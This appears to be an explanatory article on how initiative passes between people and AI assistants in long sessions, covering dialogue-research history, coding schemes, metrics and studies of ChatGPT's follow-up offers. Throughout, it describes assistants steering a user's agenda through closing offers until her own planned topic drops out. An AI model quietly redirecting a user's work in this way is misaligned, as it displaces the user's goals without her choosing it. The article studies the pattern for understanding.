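# How initiative shifts from people to AI assistants in long interactive work

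## What initiative means in work shared with a computer

Initiative is the lead in a joint activity, and whoever holds it decides what happens next. The term comes from research on dialogue and human–computer interaction. Researchers in these fields have studied how the lead passes between a person and a program since 1970. Initiative matters more now that people work for hours with AI assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write fluent replies from very large bodies of text. These assistants can suggest the next piece of work and often do it too.

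Suppose a user spends an afternoon drafting a report on a town's bus service with an assistant. At first she asks for an outline with three topics, then a shorter introduction, then a table of passenger figures, and the assistant does each task and waits for the next instruction. After an hour or so, it starts ending its answers with offers, such as adding a section on fares or comparing the town with two of its neighbors. She accepts both with one-word replies. By evening the report has two chapters she had not planned, and her third topic, the night buses, has not come up again. She approved every step and disliked none of them, but at some point in the afternoon the assistant began determining what came next.

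She lost control of the agenda, meaning the goals and subtasks that the partners pursue and their order. Her assistant is a mixed-initiative system, in which either the person or the computer may take the lead as the work requires. In *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research wrote that partners in a joint activity need a shared view of its setting and goals, and of what each will contribute and when. The user and her assistant never settled whether it was supposed to suggest chapters, but it suggested some and she accepted them as they came.

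### Dialogue initiative and task initiative

Early computational models of conversation tracked a single lead that passed back and forth. In 1997, Chu-Carroll and Brown of Bell Laboratories argued in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* that there are two leads to track. They gave the example of a student who wants to take a course in natural language processing to meet her seminar requirement and asks an adviser who is teaching it.

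The adviser might answer the question by naming the teacher, Dr. Smith. The student then keeps the lead and decides what to ask or do next. Or the adviser might reply that the student cannot take the course because she has not taken its prerequisite, a course in AI. By bringing up the prerequisite, the adviser has taken the dialogue initiative, the lead in deciding what the conversation is about at this moment. The student must still work out how to meet her requirement. In a third version, the adviser also suggests that she take distributed programming to meet the requirement and sign up for natural language processing as a listener. The adviser now has the task initiative as well, the lead in proposing what actions the partners should take to reach the goal.

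The last two replies look the same in a model with a single lead, since the adviser takes over in both. Under Chu-Carroll and Brown's test, a speaker takes task initiative by directly proposing actions. The actions may serve the goal itself, as in "Let's send engine E2 to Corning," a line typical of the rail-freight planning dialogues they studied. They may also concern how the partners plan, such as which problem to look at first. This second kind is easy to overlook in work with an assistant. Someone who asks "Shall we do the fares next?" is taking task initiative, even though the question concerns only the order of work.

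Dialogue initiative concerns what the partners believe, such as whether a plan will work. A partner can easily take it without taking the task initiative, for instance by objecting that another engine is already using the track. But a partner who takes the task initiative also takes the dialogue initiative, because proposing an action means trying to get the other person to agree that it should happen.

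In practice the two often come apart. Chu-Carroll and Brown labeled 1,042 turns of the freight dialogues, in which one partner had the role of a manager and the other that of the system. The system held the dialogue initiative in about 30 percent of turns but the task initiative in only 4 percent. In roughly a quarter of all turns it led the talk while the manager kept the lead in the plan. The exact share deserves some caution, because the coders who checked a sample of the labels did not agree reliably on who held the task initiative. The balance also depends heavily on the kind of work. In airline-reservation dialogues the travel agent held the task initiative in 58 percent of turns, and in an exercise where one partner guided another along a map, the instruction giver held it in every turn. So there is no natural share against which to call an assistant too forward. (The same paper goes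 on to a model that predicts the next holder of each lead from cues in the talk.)

An assistant takes the dialogue initiative when it points out that the passenger figures do not add up to the stated total. It usually does so too when it asks a clarifying question, which is meant to find out what the user wants before it goes on, such as whether "last year" means the calendar year or the school year. It takes the task initiative when it makes a follow-up offer, a proposal for the next step added to the end of its answer. By Chu-Carroll and Brown's definition, the assistant has taken the task initiative in that turn even if the user ignores the offer, but the agenda changes only if she accepts it. One offer to write a chapter on fares is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is directing the session, and a long string of accepted offers is much better evidence.

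### Authority, autonomy and persuasion

Three other things tend to get mixed up with initiative. Authority causes the most confusion, because a person who can approve or stop every action seems to be in charge.

In LookOut, a scheduling program described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999), the program could take the initiative while the user kept authority over the result. LookOut ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, it estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to see the calendar or make an appointment. In one mode, if the likelihood was high enough to justify asking, an animated character appeared and asked about setting up an appointment. The user could say "yes" or "go away." After a "yes," the program filled in the appointment and left it on the screen for the user to correct and save.

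LookOut had the initiative because it picked both the subject and the moment, though the user had the final say at each point. It also had a manual mode, in which it acted only when the user clicked an icon. Switching to manual mode moved the initiative to the user, who still had the final say.

With LookOut, the difference mattered little, because the user could dismiss an unwanted appointment with a word or a click. Over a long session the effect can build up, because users can approve or reject only what is proposed. In the bus report, nobody asked the user whether to drop the night buses, so she had no proposal to refuse. She had lost the initiative but not her authority, since she could have raised the subject at any time and taken back the lead with a single sentence, provided she remembered there was an issue to raise.

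Initiative is different from autonomy, which is how long a system works alone. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory distinguished the two in her debate with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, published in 1997 as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Her list of what separates a software agent from ordinary software includes being "proactive" and, as a separate entry, being able to keep running while the user does other things. Two programs from her laboratory show why the list needs both. Kasbah was an electronic marketplace where a user could create an agent to sell, say, a second-hand CD. The user told it to ask $12, accept no less than $9, finish within two months and hold its price until near the end. The agent then haggled on its own for weeks, but the user had set the goal, the limits and even the bargaining style. Letizia was nearly the opposite. As the user browsed the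 Web, it looked ahead along the links and pointed out pages that matched her interests. It did nothing without her except look, but its purpose was to bring up things she had not asked for.

The same holds for present-day agents, language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. One agent may work for hours through a list the user wrote, while another may stop after every step to propose the next one. The second is less autonomous but may have much more influence over the agenda.

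Finally, persuasion changes a person's opinion, which can happen without any shift in initiative. A user who asks for the strongest objections to her own conclusion, reads them and gives the conclusion up has been persuaded, but she chose to raise the question and held the initiative throughout. In the bus-report session, the user lost the initiative without being persuaded. The assistant argued for nothing, and her views on buses were the same in the evening as at noon, but the report had become a different one. A study that measured only her attitudes would therefore have found no effect.

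### Where the idea came from

Jiang and Arkin (2015), in a survey of robots that share the lead with people, trace the term "mixed-initiative" to Jaime Carbonell's *AI in CAI* (1970), where CAI stands for computer-assisted instruction. Carbonell worked at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, and his program SCHOLAR tutored students in the geography of South America. Bobrow's *Natural Communication with Computers III*, a report on the company's language research from the same year, contrasts SCHOLAR with conventional teaching programs, which led students through prepared frames. SCHOLAR instead put together its questions and answers from a semantic network, a store of linked concepts and facts. The report recommends it for users who want to learn only part of a subject and to guide the conversation. This design helped SCHOLAR share the lead, because a program that can only play back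 prepared exchanges cannot follow a student who changes the topic.

Carbonell and Collins (1974) printed a sample session with SCHOLAR in which the student asks to hear something about Peru while one of the program's questions is still open. The program lists a few facts, then prints a line inviting the student either to answer the earlier question or to ask a new one. The student could change the subject at will, but the program selected the facts to present, using numerical tags to pick the most important. In later terms, SCHOLAR shared the dialogue initiative with the student. The goal of the session, learning geography, was hardly in dispute.

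By the 1990s the argument had moved to everyday software, most famously in the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects, acts in small reversible steps and sees the result at once. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films on a chart of year against popularity, which the user narrowed down by moving sliders. The screen changed only in response to the user's actions. He argued that users can predict what such a system will do and so can take responsibility for the outcome, a point he stressed repeatedly. He also doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people notice in a visual display. On a chart of 4,700 young offenders, for example, his group noticed odd lines that looked like a software bug but turned out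 to be drug arrests from one county on one day.

Maes answered that the software of the time required users to take all the initiative, and that this could not last. The Web was vast, disordered and always changing. Most new users had no training, and the number of things they had to keep track of kept growing. She argued that people with too much to do delegate. She responded to the charge that users of agents give up control by comparing them to a car mechanic's customer, who says what needs fixing and is glad to leave the details to someone else. She also limited her claim to cases where a mistake does little harm, such as a badly chosen Web page.

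The mechanic example is a good argument for autonomy but a weaker one for initiative, because the customer decided that the car needed repair. Several of Maes's own programs went further by suggesting things the user would never have thought of, which she considered an advantage. One of them, Yenta, introduced people to strangers who shared a rare interest.

Maes and Shneiderman ended closer together than the title of their debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to bypass them and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms below the surface as long as what the user sees stays predictable, as in a car whose engine adjusts itself while the pedals work as they always have. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to subject matter, since he studied trained professionals with well-ordered data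 and she studied casual users of the Web. That explains a good deal of it but probably not all, because they also differed about what people want. She thought that people sometimes want to sit back and have a film suggested to them, while he thought that people want to feel they did the job themselves. Both argued largely from demonstrations, and Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks.

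Two years later, the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), a set of three essays by James Allen, Horvitz and Curry Guinn that offered a way past the dispute. Marti Hearst, who introduced the essays, defined mixed-initiative interaction as a flexible strategy in which each agent, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Allen added, in an essay that Jiang and Arkin quote, that the partners negotiate their roles as they work instead of fixing them in advance. In *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, Horvitz called for interfaces that interweave direct control with automation, siding with neither camp.

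Under Hearst's definition, whoever is better suited to contribute should do so, but the definition doesn't specify whether the computer may contribute goals as well as means. Later authors disagree on this. *Mixed initiative*, a course text on dialogue systems, reserves the higher goals for the human user. The system handles the details, and it may warn that a goal needs to change but may not propose one of its own. Ferguson and Allen (2005) hold in *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* that in true mixed-initiative dialogue, goals can come from either the user or the system. When the assistant in the bus-report session proposed a chapter on fares, it overstepped its role on the first view but acted within it on the second.

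## How to tell who holds the initiative

Someone has to go through the bus-report user's session and decide who led each turn to find where she lost the lead. In the late 1980s, researchers worked out rules for doing this with human conversations. Later researchers replaced the human coder with software and then with language models, but they kept many of the early definitions and still faced some of the same problems.

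### Coding control by hand

A coder sorts each utterance into one of four types, and the type determines who has conversational control, meaning whose purpose the current stretch of talk serves. Steve Whittaker and Phil Stenton proposed these rules in 1988, and *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (Walker and Whittaker, 1990) tested them on four sets of conversations.

- After an assertion, which states a fact, the speaker has control, unless the assertion answers a question.
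- After a command, which tries to get something done, the speaker has control.
- After a question, the speaker has control, unless the question responds to another question or to a command.
- After a prompt, such as "yeah" or "okay," which has no content of its own, the listener has control.

When someone answers a question, the questioner keeps control because the answer serves the questioner's purpose. A "yes" or "no" that answers a question counts as an assertion, and the questioner keeps control in that case too.

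Control can shift in three ways. In an abdication, the person in control gives up the lead with a reply that adds nothing new, such as "okay." In a repetition or summary, that person restates something both partners already know. In an interruption, the other person takes control without waiting for either signal.

A person in control who says only "okay" abdicates, or hands over the lead, but the same word from the listener doesn't change who leads. In one call to a software help line, the expert told the client where some items had moved, the client said "That's right," and the expert said "Yeah." Because the expert had been in control, this "Yeah" gave the lead to the client, who began listing what was there. The expert met each item with "right" or "okay," which left the client in control until the client said only "Mm" and the expert asked a new question.

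Walker and Whittaker coded 1,862 turns. About half came from advice dialogues, which were calls to a radio program on personal finance and to the software help line. In the other half, an instructor guided an apprentice through assembling a plastic water pump, by telephone or by keyboard. The expert controlled 60 percent of turns in the finance calls and 51 percent in the help line calls, but 91 percent in both the telephone and keyboard versions of the pump task.

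They attribute the gap to what each partner knew. A financial adviser knows about tax, but only the caller knows the caller's income, so both must contribute. In the pump task, both partners assumed that the instructor knew everything necessary. The apprentice took control mainly when that assumption failed, for instance when a part did not fit and the instructor could not see the problem.

The types of shift also differed. Summaries and repetitions made up about a quarter of shifts in the advice dialogues but only 6 or 7 percent in the pump task. Interruptions made up a little over a third of shifts in the advice dialogues, 48 percent in the telephone pump task and 67 percent in the keyboard version. Apprentices made 73 percent of the interruptions in the pump task, while clients made only 29 percent in the advice dialogues. An instructor who expects no contribution rarely pauses to invite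 one, so the apprentice has to interrupt.

Walker and Whittaker studied only 24 conversations, but they checked whether the boundaries set by their rules matched real shifts in the conversation by looking at pronouns such as "it" and "they," which usually refer to something still under discussion. In the finance calls, only 1 of 106 such pronouns in segments that followed an abdication referred back across the boundary, against 7 of 34 after an interruption. This suggests that the partners had usually finished with a topic when one of them abdicated, while interruptions tended to stay on it. The difference was smaller in the support calls (4 of 50 against 8 of 48).

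They also argued that a listener has to interrupt on hearing something false, ambiguous or unworkable, so one who lets a statement pass without interrupting has in effect agreed to it. This inference is reasonable for a telephone call, but much less safe for a thousand-word answer from a language model, which the user may only have skimmed.

### Predicting who will lead next

The 1990 rules track only one kind of initiative. Chu-Carroll and Brown, whose course-advice example separated task initiative from dialogue initiative, also built a program that predicts who will hold each in the next turn. For each kind, the program stores two numbers that add up to 1, which represent how strongly the evidence so far favors the speaker and the hearer. It updates these numbers after every turn, using eight types of cue.

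| Cue in the current turn | Example | Who should lead next | Initiative affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | "Any suggestions?" or "Let me handle this one." | Hearer if the speaker gives up the lead, speaker if the speaker claims it | Both |
| Silence at the end | A noticeable pause | Hearer | Both |
| No new information | "Okay," or repeating the plan | Hearer | Both |
| Question | "How far is it from Bath to Corning?" | Speaker for a question of fact, hearer for a request to judge a plan | Dialogue |
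| Obligation fulfilled | Supplying the suggestion that the other asked for | Hearer | Both, or dialogue only |
| Invalidity | Planning to make orange juice without fetching oranges | Hearer | Both for actions, dialogue for beliefs |
| Suboptimality | Asking about Friday when Thursday still has seats | Hearer | Both |
| Ambiguity | "Take one of the engines from Corning." | Hearer | Both for actions, dialogue for beliefs |

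Chu-Carroll and Brown call the last three cues analytical. A program cannot recognize them from the wording alone, because only a hearer who knows about the oranges or the seats can tell that something is wrong.

To combine the cues, the program uses Dempster's rule, which comes from a mathematical theory of evidence called Dempster–Shafer theory. In this theory a cue can support one partner with a certain weight and leave the rest undecided, so that weak evidence for the hearer does not count as evidence for the speaker. Suppose the speaker's number is *x*, the hearer's is 1 − *x*, and a cue points to the hearer with weight *w*. The rule discards the contradictory part, *xw*, where the old numbers favor the speaker and the cue favors the hearer. It then rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1:

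speaker = *x*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *xw*)

hearer = (1 − *x*) / (1 − *xw*)

In an invented example, the speaker starts at 0.7 and the hearer at 0.3. A cue of weight 0.35 changes these values to about 0.60 and 0.40, so the speaker still leads. A second cue of equal weight in the same turn changes them to 0.496 and 0.504, and the program predicts that the hearer will lead. An "okay" followed by a silence might change the prediction in this way where the "okay" alone would not. After the turn, the program swaps the two roles, since the hearer usually speaks next, and reads the cues in the new turn.

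The program learns the weights from labeled dialogues. Each cue's weight starts as entirely "undecided", so the cue has no effect. When the program predicts the wrong holder, it moves a fixed amount of weight from "undecided" to the partner who took the lead. A cue gains credit when it leads to correct predictions, and a cue with credit isn't changed after a single miss. Chu-Carroll and Brown tried three versions of this adjustment with 19 step sizes each, always testing on speakers who were not in the training data. The version with credit and a step of 0.35 worked best.

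The weights were trained on the 1991 rail-freight dialogues and tested on four other collections. The baseline for comparison used no cues and always predicted that the current holder would keep the initiative.

| Dialogues | Turns | Expert holds task / dialogue initiative | Task predictions correct, without and with cues | Dialogue predictions correct, without and with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
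| Rail freight, 1991 | 1,042 | 3.9% / 29.8% | 96.8%, 99.1% | 74.9%, 87.8% |
| Rail freight, 1993 | 256 | 14.4% / 39.5% | 93.3%, 97.7% | 73.8%, 84.8% |
| Airline reservations | 332 | 58.4% / 58.1% | 92.8%, 95.2% | 74.4%, 84.6% |
| Map directions | 320 | 100% / 86.6% | 100%, 100% | 84.4%, 92.8% |
| Casual talk about credit cards | 282 | none / 59.9% | none | 68.4%, 76.6% |

The cues improved the prediction of dialogue initiative by 8 to 13 percentage points in every collection, including the one with no task, which is good evidence that they carry over from one kind of conversation to another. The 99.1 percent accuracy for task initiative mostly reflects how rarely it changed hands in the 1991 dialogues. Always predicting no change was wrong in only 33 of 1,042 turns, and the cues reduced the number of errors to 9.

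The program did worst when an analytical cue was present, missing six of eleven shifts in task initiative (55 percent). Eleven shifts are too few to give a reliable rate, but these are the moments that matter most for an agenda, because spotting a flaw in a plan and proposing another is a central case of taking the task initiative. Chu-Carroll and Brown had also marked the cues by hand. A working system would have to detect them itself and would presumably make more mistakes.

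Another problem is that the coders agreed only weakly on task initiative. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, was 0.57 for task initiative and 0.69 for dialogue initiative. By the convention that Chu-Carroll and Brown cite, even tentative conclusions require a kappa of at least 0.67. They point out that kappa tends to be low when one answer is far more common than the other, as it was here. That is a fair defense of the coders, but it doesn't show how often they would agree in sessions where task initiative moves back and forth.

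### A session with a language model

Both schemes are based on conversations between people. To see how they apply to a language model, suppose the bus-report user proposes starting with the passenger figures and asks which routes lost riders last year. The assistant names three routes. She asks why they lost riders. The assistant gives twenty sentences of reasons, then asks whether she would like a section on fares. She types "Yes." The assistant writes the section and asks whether it should compare the town with two of its neighbors.

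| Turn | What happens | Conversational control | Dialogue initiative | Task initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User proposes a starting point and asks a question | User | User | User |
| 2 | Assistant answers | User | User | User |
| 3 | User asks why | User | User | User |
| 4 | Assistant answers at length and offers a section on fares | User for twenty sentences, then assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
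| 5 | User says "Yes" | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| 6 | Assistant writes the section and offers a comparison | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |

The assistant keeps control in the fifth turn, even though the user has just made a decision, because under the 1990 rules her "Yes" is an assertion that answers the assistant's question. "Okay" would have been a prompt, which would also have left control with the assistant. "Go ahead" has the form of a command, but Walker and Whittaker coded it as a prompt in one of the radio calls. Her "Yes" also adds no new information and fulfills the obligation to reply, which are both cues in Chu-Carroll and Brown's scheme that the assistant will lead next. She used her authority to approve a section that the assistant had proposed.

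Saying "No" would not have returned control to her either, since it only answers the question. She would have regained it with "Yes, but do the night buses first," because the second half is her own command. Under these rules, a user takes back the lead by adding something, whether or not she accepts the offer. The rules also don't distinguish a "Yes" that gives the report a new section from a "No" that leaves it unchanged, so a coder who wants to track the agenda has to record acceptance separately.

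The fourth turn is harder to code. Its first twenty sentences serve the user's question, and the last serves the assistant's proposal. A coder who works sentence by sentence will find that the user controlled nearly all of the turn. Chu-Carroll and Brown give a speaker the task initiative for the whole turn if any utterance in it proposes how to do the task, so under their rule the closing sentence gives it to the assistant. Both results are valid, because coding by sentence shows whose purpose most of the text served, while Chu-Carroll and Brown's rule shows who was proposing the next step.

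Under the 1990 rules, this offer also counts as an interruption, because the user had neither abdicated nor summed up when the assistant took control. It does not feel like one, since it comes politely at the end of a full answer to her question.

The rules also handle requests for text poorly. If the user had typed "Explain the losses" instead of asking why, she would have given a command, and the exception for assertions covers only answers to questions. Taken literally, the rules would then assign control to the assistant as soon as it began explaining. This seldom mattered in the pump task, where the apprentice carried out commands by hand. A language model usually carries out a command by writing, so a coder would do better to treat requests for text as questions.

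Chu-Carroll and Brown's program would probably have missed the shift in the fourth turn. It predicts who will lead from cues in the previous turn, and it treats a factual question such as "why?" as a sign that the user will keep the lead. In the 1991 dialogues, the program missed 13 of the 31 shifts in dialogue initiative that followed such questions. Some of these misses occurred because the hearer offered help beyond the answer. If an assistant regularly ended its answers with an offer, the program would repeatedly make the same error.

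### Measuring initiative in large collections

Hand coding is too slow for collections with thousands of dialogues. Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2020), in *An Analysis of Mixed Initiative and Collaboration in Information-Seeking Dialogues*, replaced it with simple counts, which they applied to more than 97,000 dialogues from ten collections. They extended the method to 16 collections in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021). The later version has four measures, each computed for the assistant and for the seeker, the person who wants information:

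- Volume is the amount of text each one writes.
- Direction is the number of sentences in which each one asks a question, makes a request or states a need.
- Information is the number of recurring words that each one introduced.
- Repetition is how often each one picks up recurring words that the other introduced.

A single formula then compares the two partners on each measure. If *A* is the assistant's score and *S* the seeker's, the balance is (*A* − *S*) / (*A* + *S*), which runs from −1, when the seeker has everything, to 1, when the assistant does. In the paper's example, a short chat about films, the assistant asks all three questions, so the balance for Direction is 1. Each partner introduces one recurring word, "movie" and "horror," so the balance for Information is 0. Only the assistant takes up the other's word, which gives 1 for Repetition. The assistant also writes 234 of the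 320 characters, a balance of 0.46 for Volume. (The paper prints 0.62 because of an arithmetic slip.)

Vakulenko and colleagues obtained 560 online conversations in which professional librarians helped people find information. The balance for Direction was 0.30, so the librarians asked more than the people they were helping. It was −0.42 in one collection where volunteers acted out similar searches in a laboratory. People trained to help seem to take more of the lead than amateurs do, at least by asking questions. A high score for the assistant therefore doesn't prove that it has taken over someone's agenda, since the librarians were presumably asking to find out what the seeker wanted.

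The measures can also pick out chatbots that ask too much. Vakulenko and colleagues compared 28 chatbot models with conversations between people and correctly identified the model tuned to be inquisitive. The model closest to the human pattern was also the one human judges had found most interesting. The same approach did not work on two other chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku.

To count Direction, software has to decide which sentences show initiative. The classifier in the 2021 study was right on 92 percent of 1,494 sentences that two of the researchers checked by hand. But on posts from a technical support forum, its F1 score was only 0.17 against paid annotators' labels, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. In 70 percent of the errors, the software marked initiative where the annotators had not. Most of the helpers' posts contained a request for feedback, such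 as a closing line that they looked forward to a response. Vakulenko and colleagues think the annotators overlooked these requests, but the annotators may equally have thought that a polite closing line did not count. It is similarly unclear whether a chat assistant's follow-up offers should count.

In the six-turn bus session, the user had all the initiative in the first half and the assistant had all of it in the second. But each asked two questions, so the balance for Direction is exactly 0, the same as if they had shared the initiative equally throughout. Detecting a handover requires computing the measure separately for different parts of the session. Volume is of little use here. If the user types 200 characters and the assistant 6,000, the balance is 0.94, and it would be about as high if the assistant had only followed orders.

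### Using language models as coders

Since 2024, several research groups have had language models do the coding. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, built a shared workspace where people and agents plan trips, write surveys of related research and analyze data. A language model judges whether each message takes the initiative, following Chu-Carroll and Brown's definitions and even their example of sending engine E2 to Corning. The score for a session is its Initiative Entropy, which for two partners is

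*H* = −*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ − *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the partners' shares of the messages that take the initiative. It is 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when one partner has them all. In a session that planned a trip to London, the user had 6 of the 11 such messages and the agent had 5, which gives 0.994. In a session on related research the user had three of four, and the score fell to 0.811. In an analysis of birth rates the agent had all five, so the score was 0.

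Follow-up offers strongly affect these codes. In the London session, the agent answered a question about the Tower of London and asked whether to make it a priority, which counted as taking the initiative, while a message that only summarized three papers in the related-research session did not. The bus session would therefore have two initiative-taking messages from each partner and an entropy of 1, the highest possible score.

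Unlike the balance formula, entropy does not show which partner leads. A session in which the agent had three of the four messages would also score 0.811. This makes some later results hard to interpret. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure for agents working with simulated users. When the two were equal partners, the entropy was 0.79 in coding tasks and 0.95 in research tasks. In a setting meant to give the human side more of the lead, it was 0.76 and 0.96. Wu and colleagues conclude that the initiative had moved between the partners without becoming much more or less evenly shared. The scores fit that conclusion, but they would look the same if the initiative had hardly moved, which is quite possible because the simulated user in this setting only volunteered some prepared information at one fixed point.

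The judge is not very reliable either. On 60 messages, its average kappa with two human annotators was 0.425, and the agreement among all three was 0.310. Shao and colleagues call this moderate, but it is well below what Chu-Carroll and Brown's coders achieved. One reason may be that the printed prompt has a slot for the message being judged but not for the one before it. Both older schemes depend heavily on whether an utterance answers a question, which the judge cannot tell from "data from 2020 to 2022" alone. The instructions also exclude requests for clarification, but one of the coded examples counts a question about which years the user had in mind.

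*Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) reports that initiative changed hands 2.4 times per trial when people and a robot worked together on a physical task using the system under study, and 0.9 times with a simpler language-model system. Such a count would include the single handover in the bus session, which does not show up in the entropy. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) counts a robot's utterance as initiative only if it introduces a new topic, and treats questions that extend the current topic as responses. By that rule, an offer to explain the bus losses in more detail would be a response, while an offer to write about fares could count as initiative. This distinction is useful for work on a document, but a single researcher did the coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

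Two studies from 2026 also record how the partner responds. One of them, *CoWriter* (2026), studies people and language models writing together. It uses a model to identify every question, choice, request for action and proposal for a next step, and to note whether the partner addressed it directly in the next turn. A clear refusal would presumably count as addressing it, so the label shows that the partner responded to a proposal, but not that the proposal changed the plan.

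In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring acceptance. They label whether the user went along with the assistant's closing question or request, did not, or had none to respond to. Two people who labeled a sample of these turns reached a kappa of 0.83, far above the figures for who holds the initiative. It is probably easier to see whether someone took up an offer than to decide whose purpose a passage serves. The language model that labeled the full collection was less reliable and matched the human labels in 75 percent of the sample.

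## How a chat assistant comes to lead the conversation

The bus-report user lost the lead in four steps. The assistant ended an answer with an offer, she accepted it with one word, the next answer built on the offer, and the night buses never came up again. Researchers have counted offers and acceptances in hundreds of thousands of real exchanges. There is much less evidence for the last two steps, and most of it comes from tests with scripted users and conversations that language models generated by themselves.

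### From an offer to an agenda

*GPT‑5.3 Instant* (OpenAI, March 2026), the announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, promises smoother everyday conversations with fewer "dead ends." A sample reply published with it is a good example of a closing offer. The model calculates that an arrow can fly 845 meters in theory and 200 to 350 in practice. It then recommends adding air resistance as "much more interesting," asks what the distance and type of bow are and whether the scenario is realistic, and offers to model the flight in detail.

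The user can now continue by filling in three blanks, while changing direction would mean thinking of another question and typing it. This difference in effort is probably a large part of why users accept closing offers, but that is an inference, because a chat log doesn't record the questions a user might have asked instead. Some people find the offers intrusive. In *Serious Report*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user complained, without giving a count, that a large share of GPT-5.6's replies ended with two or three suggested next steps.

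A chat model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. When a user responds to an assistant's offer with only "yes," the clearest description of the task is the offer itself. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared replies that models wrote with and without the assistant's earlier turns in view. Those turns helped most when the user was following up, and made little difference when the user made a new, self-contained request. The paper compared the quality of the replies rather than who set their direction, but its finding is consistent with the idea that a user who only says "yes" leaves the assistant's wording to define the work.

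It is harder to show that accepted offers push other subjects out. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) tracks keywords through conversations and reports that words from the first seven turns kept more weight later on when language models had generated the conversation than when people had. Models seem to stay with subjects already raised. But no users took part in the generated conversations, and the result doesn't explain why the night buses dropped out of this one. The user mentioned them in her first request, so a preference for early topics should have kept them in the conversation. A simpler explanation is that each accepted offer used up a turn in which she might have mentioned them again, though nobody seems to have tested this.

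People also depart from their plans without being led by an assistant. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), developers stated what they wanted from their conversations with an assistant. All their prompts fully matched that intention in only 38.5 percent of the conversations. The figure covers both a plain assistant and a proactive one, so a change of subject does not by itself show that the assistant took the lead.

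### What 300 people did with ChatGPT's suggestions

In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam and colleagues counted how often ChatGPT tried to steer the conversation and how often users went along. They recruited 300 people, half in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, France and Spain, who requested their chat histories from OpenAI and donated them. The donors were regular users, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and 63 percent were under 35. The analysis covers about 756,000 turns in 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025. Donors wrote much of this before anyone asked them for it, so they were unlikely to be performing for researchers.

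GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the labeling. When ChatGPT ended a message with a question or request, the turn counted as followed if the user accepted what ChatGPT proposed or gave the information it asked for. A conversation counted as followed if at least one of its turns did.

This definition is broad enough that a user follows a suggestion even when she answers a question about her own request, such as what she means by "last year". The counts therefore include both offers that change the agenda and clarifying questions that don't.

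ChatGPT tried to steer the conversation in 42.9 percent of all turns. Users followed in 18.3 percent of turns and did not follow in 24.6 percent, so about 43 percent of the attempts succeeded. Of all conversations, 30.1 percent contained at least one successful attempt, 30.2 percent contained only unsuccessful attempts, and the rest contained no attempts.

These averages combine conversations from before and after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. After the release, the assistant tried to steer the conversation in a larger share of turns, and the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent.

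The figure of almost 50 percent is the share of multi-turn conversations in which the user followed ChatGPT at least once, not the share of suggestions that users accepted or of turns that ChatGPT led. The paper is not quite consistent about this. Its introduction clearly refers to conversations, but its results section gives the same numbers while discussing turns, and adds that conversations without any steering remained the majority throughout. That is hard to reconcile with users following a suggestion in almost half of them. The upward trend is probably real, but the exact level is less certain.

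A count of this kind also rises when conversations get longer, even if users are no more willing to follow suggestions. As an invented example, suppose a user has a 5 percent chance of following each of ChatGPT's suggestions, independent of the others. The chance that the user follows at least one of *n* suggestions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 26 percent for six suggestions and 46 percent for twelve.

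Conversations in which people followed the assistant's suggestions grew longer after GPT-4o. Karnam and colleagues take this as a sign that successful steering encourages people to keep talking. That may be true, but people also have more chances to follow a suggestion in a long conversation. In the experiment with software developers, participants wrote an average of 3.1 prompts per conversation with the plain assistant and 3.3 with the proactive one, so the effect is probably modest at most for that kind of work.

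The timing of the rise suggests that GPT-4o caused it but does not prove it. The study had no comparable group that stayed with the old model, and people were also changing what they used ChatGPT for. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the share of conversations about programming fell by 52 percent and the share about role-play rose by 186 percent. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month grew from around 40 percent to nearly 70 percent by mid-2025. If people follow suggestions more readily in companion-like talk, this shift would explain some of the rise.

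Even if the model was responsible, the figure cannot show whether users became more willing to follow its suggestions. If ChatGPT made more suggestions and users accepted the same fraction as before, more conversations would contain an accepted one. Karnam and colleagues think ChatGPT made more suggestions and users also became more willing to accept them. To separate the two, someone would have to give similar users the same model with and without closing offers.

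### Work, advice and company

GPT-4o also labeled the role that users gave ChatGPT in each turn. Users followed at least one suggestion in 42.3 percent of conversations where ChatGPT acted as a companion, 34.4 percent where it acted as an assistant carrying out tasks, and 25.3 percent where it acted as an adviser. Karnam and colleagues conclude that people follow suggestions more readily in personal or emotional conversations.

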